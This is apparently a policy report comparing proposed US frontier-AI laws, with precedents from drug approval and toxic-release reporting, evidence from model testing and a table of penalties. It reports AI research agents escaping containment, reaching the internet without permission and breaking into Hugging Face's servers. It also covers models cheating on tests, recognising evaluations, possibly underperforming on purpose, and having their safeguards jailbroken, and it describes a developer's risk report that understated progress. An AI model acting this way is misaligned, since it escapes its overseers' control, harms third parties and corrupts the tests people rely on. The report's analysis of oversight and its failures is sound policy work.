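Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has to decide whether the weak filters create an imminent risk of a biological attack that would kill or injure more than 50 people. If so, the Commerce Department is notified within 72 hours after the assessment ends and can block the model. If the evaluator thinks the danger is serious but not imminent, the release goes ahead.

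Under the **SAFE AI Act**, government evaluators test the model in March, before the company's staff can use it. If the standard requires filters that stop 99% of harmful requests, the company has to improve its filters before April. The Commerce Secretary can still block the model's release in May if it meets the standard but seems too dangerous.

Under the **MONITOR Act**, the company's staff can start using the model in April, assuming that approval covers only release. A verification organisation tests the model and reports its weak filters. The government can refuse approval until the company improves them. If the government has not decided by May, the public has to wait.

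The order changes if the model is poor at biology but can do most of an AI researcher's work. The company wants to use thousands of copies to design its next model and has no plans to sell access. A rule requiring approval for releases would not apply. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the verification organisation would assess the risk from internal use, and the Secretary could stop that use if a catastrophe was imminent. Only the SAFE draft would clearly let officials limit the speed of the work or require human oversight before an emergency arose.

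### Who should decide on release

ARI argued that the July FRONTIER Act leaves companies to weigh the risks and benefits of releasing a dangerous model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. It welcomed the emergency power but did not think this made up for leaving the first decision to developers. ARI also criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

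For the largest developers, that description leaves out the verification organisation, which would apply the same cost-benefit test and could disagree publicly. But ARI is right about who makes the decision, because the organisation's disagreement would not stop the release.

On 16 September, ARI and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders with broader demands. They asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government, not AI companies (ARI, 2026). They also asked for mandatory independent evaluations before internal and external deployment, and for states to keep the right to go further. The signers included Consumer Reports, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies.

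The SAFE draft, which came out more than two months later, appears to meet all three demands. Trahan's revision meets the demand on state laws and requires independent assessments, but does not require a company to wait for an assessment or to meet a government standard. The MONITOR Act would let the government decide on release, but release approval alone would not meet the demand on internal use.

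*Congress moves at tech pace* praised the July bill's sponsors for moving quickly, and its writer had called the earlier draft "the best AI bill that Congress hasn't introduced yet". The main argument for the bill is its flexibility. Verification organisations could change their tests as models changed, without waiting for an agency to rewrite a standard. The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an organisation's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Several organisations might also try different methods, so a flaw in one test would not affect every developer.

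That is a good reason to let specialists choose the tests, but not to let a company release a model that has failed them. Congress could keep the private organisations and still make release depend on the test results, as the MONITOR Act would. The better argument for the July bill is that evaluators make mistakes, and a mistaken refusal could delay useful medicines or security tools. Its sponsors accept some dangerous releases to avoid such delays, and rely on the emergency power to stop the worst.

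How well an emergency power works depends on how often danger is both obvious and imminent. The Secretary would have a clear case for acting if a company caught a model breaking into other firms' networks, but not if a model slightly raised the chance of a pandemic over several years. Binding standards or approval would deal with the second model better, if the government could write sensible standards and hire enough people to apply them.

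### What could happen next

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choice after the November elections. The candidates included the FRONTIER Act and a bill that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were reportedly negotiating, though they seemed far from a deal.

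A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want the country to set safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). That figure does not show whether they would prefer audits, standards or approval.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will control the new Congress, so Schiff and Trahan may find it easier to get hearings if they reintroduce their bills. The bills would still need President Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Maloy is the only Republican who formally backs any of the three newest texts.

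## Drug approval and toxic-release reporting as older examples

Congress is weighing approval against disclosure for AI, with little evidence of how well either controls severe risks. Governments have used both in other fields for decades, and economists have measured the results. In the United States, drug companies have needed approval for each new drug since 1962, and factories have had to report their toxic releases since 1987.

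### Drug approval before and after 1962

Under a 1938 law, a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to send the FDA evidence that it was safe. The company could start selling if the agency did not object within 60 days, a limit that could be extended to 180. This was close to the fourth point on the scale of duties, where a developer can release unless the government issues a stop order. In 1962 Congress moved drugs to the fifth point by removing the time limit, so companies had to wait for the agency's approval. Congress also required proof that a drug worked and gave the FDA control over human trials.

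Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, created the pressure for the new law. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the old rules because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer, thought the tests inadequate. But the old law barely regulated experimental use. The political scientist David Seidman reported in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that some 1,200 American doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients got the drug, and ten babies were born with deformities.

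The best-known estimate of how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs comes from economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced an average of 41.5 "new chemical entities" a year, meaning drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before, from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall came from the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

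Peltzman found few signs that the FDA was keeping mainly ineffective drugs off the market, which would have made the drop in new drugs no loss. Using reviews by the American Medical Association, he classed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, against 2 of 94 from 1964–70. But he calculated that patients had wasted little money on such drugs compared with the value they got from good ones, partly because doctors gradually stopped prescribing the ones that did not work. He estimated that the law's net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

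That figure leaves out any gain in safety, which Peltzman treated separately. It also relies on doctors' prescriptions to show what a drug is worth. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that doctors prescribed at least one drug far more often than experts thought they should. The FDA told Nelson's subcommittee that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a significant change.

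A more damaging criticism was that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model could not explain. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas listed other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, safety testing had become more elaborate, and researchers might already have made the easier discoveries. These changes would have affected Britain too, but Britain did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971.

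Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain as a comparison. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. After further analysis, they estimated that American regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, and its companies also developed drugs for the American market, both of which would tend to make the estimate too low. Their finding is more credible than Peltzman's and still implies that approval was expensive.

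An AI approval law could be less burdensome than the 1962 drug law, which made companies prove that a drug was useful as well as safe. Proving usefulness takes large trials. An AI law could require tests only for severe dangers and let customers judge whether a model is useful. On the other hand, a six-month delay matters more for a model that competitors will overtake within a year than for a drug that doctors may prescribe for decades.

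### Two kinds of mistake

A drug regulator can cause deaths by approving a harmful drug or by delaying or refusing a helpful one, but Seidman argued that politicians pay far more attention to the first mistake. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, their families can testify, and investigators can blame a particular decision. A patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug may never have heard of it. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings about approvals were so frequent that it had not tried to count them.

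Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to wait. FDA staff told Seidman that the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972 because one official distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. In 1973 the FDA assured senators that Americans were missing no significant drug. It retracted this the following year, at a hearing where the pharmacologist William Wardell also testified. Wardell had compared British and American medicines and concluded that Britain had gained by getting effective drugs sooner.

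This imbalance may be weaker for AI, or even reversed. A blocked model is usually a finished product with a launch date, and its developer and customers know what they are missing. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, the loss was obvious within hours. A model that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic has no identifiable victims unless the pandemic happens, and perhaps not even then. An AI regulator could therefore face more pressure to approve models than the FDA did to approve drugs.

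### Deadlines and later safety problems

Deadlines are one remedy for slow reviews. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to help fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency has promised faster decisions in return. By 2008 its target was to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months.

In March of that year, Daniel Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether this haste made drugs less safe. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times, looking for later withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the most severe kind on a drug's label. They reported such problems in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July, as KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link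 Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result noticeably. Drugs that reviewers leave until the last moment may also be harder cases. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli then reanalysed the question in *Time Enough for Safety*, correcting what they considered errors in the data and allowing for other differences between the drugs. They found the link neither robust nor statistically significant.

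Later evidence supports Carpenter's general point. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators made 18.64% of them in December, more than twice an even monthly share, and approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Cohen and colleagues linked the drugs approved in these surges to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially when the regulator had rushed most. The pattern is hard to explain by one agency's legal deadlines or one disputed set of data, though it does not prove that haste caused the harm.

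For AI, this is a warning about any approval law that promises developers a quick answer without paying for enough reviewers.

### Reporting toxic releases

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, works by publicity. Large factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The programme itself doesn't limit releases. In 1988 more than 22,000 facilities reported releasing nearly 5 billion pounds of chemicals, according to *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*.

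Reported releases then fell by more than 45% for over 300 chemicals, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*. The Mackinac Center, a think tank, gives a similar figure of 42% since 1988 for the chemicals on the original list. Releases have continued to fall, but more slowly, dropping 21% over ten years according to EPA's *Toxic chemical releases have declined 21% in 10 years* (2024).

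Nobody knows how much of this fall the reporting caused. Only factories covered by the programme have to report, so researchers have no matching figures from other factories to show what would have happened without it. Many of the covered factories also faced other environmental rules. The economist Linda Bui studied petroleum refineries, comparing states with different toxics laws and examining federal and state limits on other pollutants. She concluded that public disclosure may have contributed to the fall but was not its only cause.

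The figures are also uncertain. The law lets factories estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a company can report a reduction by changing its method of calculation. A plant that drops below the reporting threshold disappears from the data even though it still pollutes. The EPA also roughly doubled the list of chemicals in 1995, and *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, a study of printed circuit board makers, notes that such additions make the national fall in releases look smaller than it was.

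Publication can also be slow. The EPA published its analysis of 2023 chemical releases in August 2025, about 20 months after the year ended (*New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives*, 2025). An AI company could replace its leading model several times in that period. SB 53 avoids most of this delay by requiring a report by the day a developer releases a model, but developers, like factories, supply the figures themselves.

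### Why restaurant grades worked

The effect of disclosure is clearer in restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They also found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by more than customers' switching to cleaner restaurants could fully explain. Restaurants seem to have become cleaner to keep their customers.

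In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues disputed the fall in hospital admissions. The rise in scores is firmer evidence of a change in behaviour, although inspectors may have become more generous once a restaurant could lose business over a bad grade.

Jin and Leslie explained in the magazine Choices that diners could judge some things for themselves before the cards, such as the state of the bathroom. Chains already had better hygiene than other restaurants on average because they had reputations to protect. The cards added an outside inspector's grade, on the same scale for every restaurant, posted where people saw it just before deciding where to eat.

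Making disclosure voluntary weakens it. From 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to publish their inspection grades, and only 58% of inspections led to a grade appearing online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to publish. But the best A-grade restaurants published less often than weaker A-grade ones, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves. Customers therefore could not tell from a missing grade whether a restaurant had done well or badly in its inspection.

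AI transparency reports lack several features that made the restaurant window cards useful. The developer writes the report, chooses its own risk thresholds and may publish it in a form few customers will read. Diners also protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant, whereas someone who uses a chatbot to write emails gains little personal protection by switching away from a model that could help a stranger build a weapon. Pressure over catastrophic risk would have to come mainly from governments, investors, employees and the press, as it did over pollution.

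### How far the examples apply to AI

Carpenter and Ezell later argued in *An FDA for AI?* that drug approval fits frontier models poorly in several ways, including the difficulty of defining the product. A model can keep changing after its tests, whereas a pharmacy sells a pill with the same formula as the one in the trial. The FDA also reviews a drug for the uses its maker claims, while a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses.

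An approval law would therefore have to define which changes require another review. Disclosure is easier to keep current as a product changes because it can be frequent and fairly cheap. Factories report every year, and inspectors return to restaurants whose kitchens may have changed since the last visit.

Approval also needs a test that people accept. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned that each could fail to reduce the risk it was meant to address or could cause new harm. Licensing would need a dedicated agency, rules on who must apply and standards for testing before release. In its brief on the paper, Stanford HAI expected these to take months or years to establish.

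The history of drug approval partly answers this objection. The FDA reviewed new drugs for 24 years before Congress required well-controlled trials in 1962, and Seidman noted that much of the early evidence amounted to testimonials. The drug company Parke-Davis sent the agency a 27-page report for one product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for its anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The 1962 law helped create the demanding tests now associated with the FDA, so Congress wouldn't need perfect AI tests before it passed an approval law. But a regulator with weak tests would make more mistakes of both kinds until it had better tests.

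Some of the difficulty would remain even then. Doctors in a drug trial can observe whether patients recover or fall ill, but AI testers cannot let a model cause a pandemic, so they measure its abilities and safeguards and infer the risk. Disclosure has a related problem, because readers need to compare results and there is no common unit for a model's danger like the pounds of chemicals that factories report or the points that restaurant inspectors award.

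Drug regulators can also correct some mistakes after a drug goes on sale. Doctors connected a distinctive pattern of birth defects to thalidomide, and the FDA can add a warning to a drug or have it withdrawn. If a terrorist gets help from a chatbot, investigators may never find out which model he used, particularly if it ran on his own computer. A developer that hosts its own model can sometimes withdraw it faster than a drug can be withdrawn, but withdrawal is impossible once strangers have downloaded the weights.

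National approval protects people less well from AI than from drugs. The FDA kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies while the drug injured babies in Europe, but an AI model released abroad could help someone attack the United States. A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that no jurisdiction can limit which AI capabilities exist by acting alone. Like Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to licensing, this argument is stronger against lasting control than against a temporary delay.

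Wardell suggested a compromise on drug approval that may suit AI better. He wanted the FDA to allow some drugs onto the market earlier, at first only for doctors and institutions equipped to monitor the effects. The Commerce Department did something similar in June 2026, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted partners before everyone else. A developer that hosts its own model can control who has an account, watch for misuse and widen access gradually.

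## What tests and published reports have revealed about frontier models

An approval law depends on tests that can tell dangerous models from acceptable ones, and a disclosure law on reports that readers can trust. Work from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons for caution about both. Outside testers have found real weaknesses in frontier models, but they often had little time and relied on the developer for much of their information. Companies have published some unwelcome facts about themselves, but outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

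### What outside testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found that people could get round every system's safeguards, though some companies' safeguards were stronger than others' and safeguards were improving. According to the British government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a general-purpose, or "universal", jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase.

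The institute helps companies strengthen their safeguards, so it may deserve part of the credit, but comparing model generations cannot separate its help from the companies' own work.

The same figures show how much a result depends on the tester's effort. Suppose a team needs ten minutes to bypass an older model's safeguards and 40 times as long, nearly seven hours, to bypass its successor's. A team that stops after an afternoon will report that the newer safeguards worked, although a more patient attacker could still defeat them. The jailbreak of Fable 5 came to light after its launch, despite weeks of government testing.

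METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, mainly evaluates what models can do. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. It also misread some detailed instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

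However, METR had too few hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It wrote that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

METR got more information for the next version, Mythos 5.1, but still had little time, as Anthropic gave it access to the model for 10 business days. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on material from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran a small number of its own tests as a supplement. This outside assessment would therefore have been unreliable if Anthropic's figures had been wrong.

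### From a test result to a pass mark

Testers are running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR often describes a model by its "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR therefore considered its measurements in that range unstable and stopped giving precise estimates for models with time horizons above 16 hours. If a model attempts five tasks once each, a single lucky success raises its score by 20 percentage points.

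The problem persisted in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If a regulator wrote today's tests into a rule, every new model might soon pass or fail them for reasons that have little to do with its abilities.

Models can also cheat on tests. The counts of cheating in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* are minimums, because the detection software may miss some attempts. In one cyber test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert at the institute, though it did no damage. The institute also reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models often recognise that they are being evaluated.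 Good behaviour in a test may therefore not continue in ordinary use.

A model that deliberately does badly on a test will look safer than it is. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not holding back. METR explained in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to a checklist had made it more confident that the results were not misleading. Using a checklist is sensible, but it means an outside tester can rule out some errors only by trusting the developer.

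Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide how much danger to accept, and developers, governments and testers have not agreed on a pass mark. The simplest one, that nobody can get round the safeguards, is impractical because every system in the British tests would have failed it. A regulator could instead require safeguards to withstand a skilled team for, say, 100 hours. It would then have to justify that figure and allow at least that long for each test. The right number would also depend on the model, since weak safeguards matter less on a model that can provide little information about pathogens. The numerical pass marks in China's filing test do not cover these dangers.

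OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a model voluntarily, but an outsider could not use Jain's explanation to judge whether another company's model met the same bar.

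### Harm before release

Tests before release come too late if a model does damage during development. That happened in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported when OpenAI disclosed its role. The main culprit was a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The company gave a fuller account in August, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

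- In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The people who later handled the security response did not know how significant this was.
- On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage. It made repairs and then resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's servers.
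- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it.
- On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

Almost eight weeks passed between the first warning and the alert, and the agents had been inside another company's systems for eight days.

A rule requiring approval before release would not have applied, because no release was planned. The damage happened during the kind of test such a rule would require. Extending the rule to internal use would not have helped either if it exempted evaluation, as SB 1047's ban did.

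The way OpenAI ran the test made the danger worse. The company gave its models weaker safeguards than its public products have, so that it could measure what the models could do. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. OpenAI concluded that agents facing apparently impossible tasks had tried increasingly risky ways to succeed. A law that requires more testing for dangerous abilities therefore also needs rules for containing the tests.

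When OpenAI went back through its training records, it also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had already become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Someone reviewing those records before the July tests might have seen the problem, although OpenAI found it with monitoring it had improved using lessons from the attack.

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models in Anthropic's own testing incidents did not have to escape, because the company had accidentally given them internet access.

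On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra, then in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

On 26 August OpenAI described plans for stronger isolation and tighter limits on internet access, but less than a month later another research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Beaumont reported that its agents had also visited government websites without authorisation.

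During that pause, OpenAI proposed checks that would begin long before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. OpenAI acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI would be difficult.

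By November OpenAI had divided its safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These staged reviews fit the events of July much better than a single check before release. But OpenAI carries out the reviews itself, and in May its staff saw a warning that the right people did not act on.

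### What companies disclose about themselves

A company's safety framework may not cover the period when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its duties under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting round oversight. It is unclear whether a research model still being tested would qualify. Outsiders also struggle to establish whether a company has followed its framework, as the unresolved complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex under SB 53 shows.

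Anthropic's risk reports go further because they cover some models that the public cannot use. In its 186-page August 2026 report, the company disclosed that it had built a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A transparency report required only at release would not have mentioned that unreleased model.

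The report also disclosed that Anthropic had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, software that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content. When the company found the gap, it raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It also raised its rating of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, highlighted these changes and noted that models had also become too capable for Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research.

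Admissions like these are credible because they hurt the company that makes them. They also show that reports offer limited protection. Anthropic could not disclose a gap it had not found, and its earlier, lower estimate of the risk was wrong for as long as the gap lasted.

A company's reassuring conclusions need more scrutiny. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which had a small sample and overly coarse answer options. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

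METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating an important field had since provided better evidence. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion for poor reasons, and an ordinary reader could not have known from its report that the reasons were poor.

### Anthropic's research speed

METR's most thorough review examined how much AI was speeding up the development of more capable AI, which matters a great deal for any rule tied to release. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from these records and did not ask to use the unreleased models.

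METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) noted that the estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's finding about well-specified tasks.

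METR also concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's comparison of the two versions, the private one that METR read gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

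The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so a law against false statements would probably not have applied to it. But it left out the uncertainty, so a reader would have thought the company was safely below a threshold that it privately believed it might have crossed.

That line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses the speed of research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February, so readers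 also had to check whether the two reports used the same threshold.

Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence behind METR's estimate. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for withholding details of how it trains models, because they could help competitors move faster and so increase the risk that the review was meant to examine. It also gave METR more access than METR had expected. Much of the evidence was open to several interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for accelerated progress,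 based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

This defence is more convincing for the training data than for the sentence in the August report, because telling the public that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two would not have taught a competitor how to train a model.

Anthropic's control over what METR published varied by review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the October review in the table, was the only one Anthropic could have vetoed outright.

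| METR's review | Evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Mostly Anthropic's data and answers, with some testing over 10 business days | Could edit the summary; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Speed of research, November | Internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

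METR had its deepest access in November, when the public could see the least of the evidence METR had relied on. In October, Anthropic removed nothing, but METR had seen only the company's own account.

Unreleased models made an important difference to the November estimate. Mowshowitz observed that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. Including unreleased models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. Reports that cover only released models can therefore miss a change in how quickly the next ones will arrive.

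### What each kind of evidence can support

If testers find a serious danger in a model and others can repeat the result, a regulator has good grounds to delay its release. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, since it may show only that one team, with the access it had, could not produce a dangerous result in ten days. That may be enough to allow a limited release with close monitoring, but not to declare the model safe for good. The case for requiring approval is therefore stronger if officials can approve a release in steps and reopen the decision when someone finds a flaw.

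Published reports are most useful for facts that others can check later, such as what a company promised, which tests it ran, and when an incident happened. They are less reliable on how large a risk is, because the company chooses the evidence and the wording. Readers had reason to trust Anthropic's figure on research speed only after METR had compared it with the unredacted report. A regulator that received the unredacted report could make the same comparison without revealing the details to competitors.

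Such a review is too slow to repeat for every release. METR needed eleven weeks of access to study one company's research, but had only ten business days to test Mythos 5.1. Longer reviews are better suited to regular inspections of a company, including its training runs and internal models. A short test just before a model's release can catch an obvious danger, but it would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

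## Fines, stop orders and other penalties compared

The penalties in frontier AI laws and bills range from $1,000 a day for a missing form in New York to ten years in prison for defying an emergency order under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Most of the fines are small compared with the largest developers' income, but which violations a law punishes matters even more than the size of the fine.

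### The penalties side by side

The table gives the penalties for developers. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the newest federal bills does not cover.

| Law or bill | What triggers a penalty | Maximum | Who enforces it | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A violation that causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, 30% for repeats | California's Attorney General | Yes, by injunction |
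| SB 53 | Missing or false document, unreported incident, broken framework | $1 million per violation | California's Attorney General | No |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Breach of any developer duty, including the release ban | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | New York's Attorney General | Yes, by injunction |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Missing or false document, unreported incident, broken framework | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | New York's Attorney General | Not because a model is dangerous |
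| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Missing or false disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Department of Financial Services | Not because a model is dangerous |
| EU AI Act | Breach of a duty, false or missing information, refusal of access, ignored order | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Yes, by order |
| China's Interim Measures | Breach of the Measures | No fine of their own, but fines under other laws can apply | CAC and other authorities | Yes, by suspending the service |
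| US export law | Export without a required licence | Civil: $300,000 before inflation adjustments, or twice the transaction's value if higher. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison | Commerce and Justice departments | Yes, though no court has tested this for access to a model |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Breach of reporting, framework or assessment duties | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in | By injunction, if the release breaks one of these duties |
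| FRONTIER Act (July) | Missing or false disclosure statement, unpaid fee | $10,000 a day | The same | By injunction |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day. If wilful, also $1 million and 10 years in prison | US Attorney General | Yes, by emergency order |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Releasing a model without complying with the testing programme | At least $1 million a day | Federal government | Only until the developer complies |
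| SAFE AI Act draft | Violations of the act | – | – | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Release without approval | – | – | Yes, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | – | – | – | Yes, by government order |

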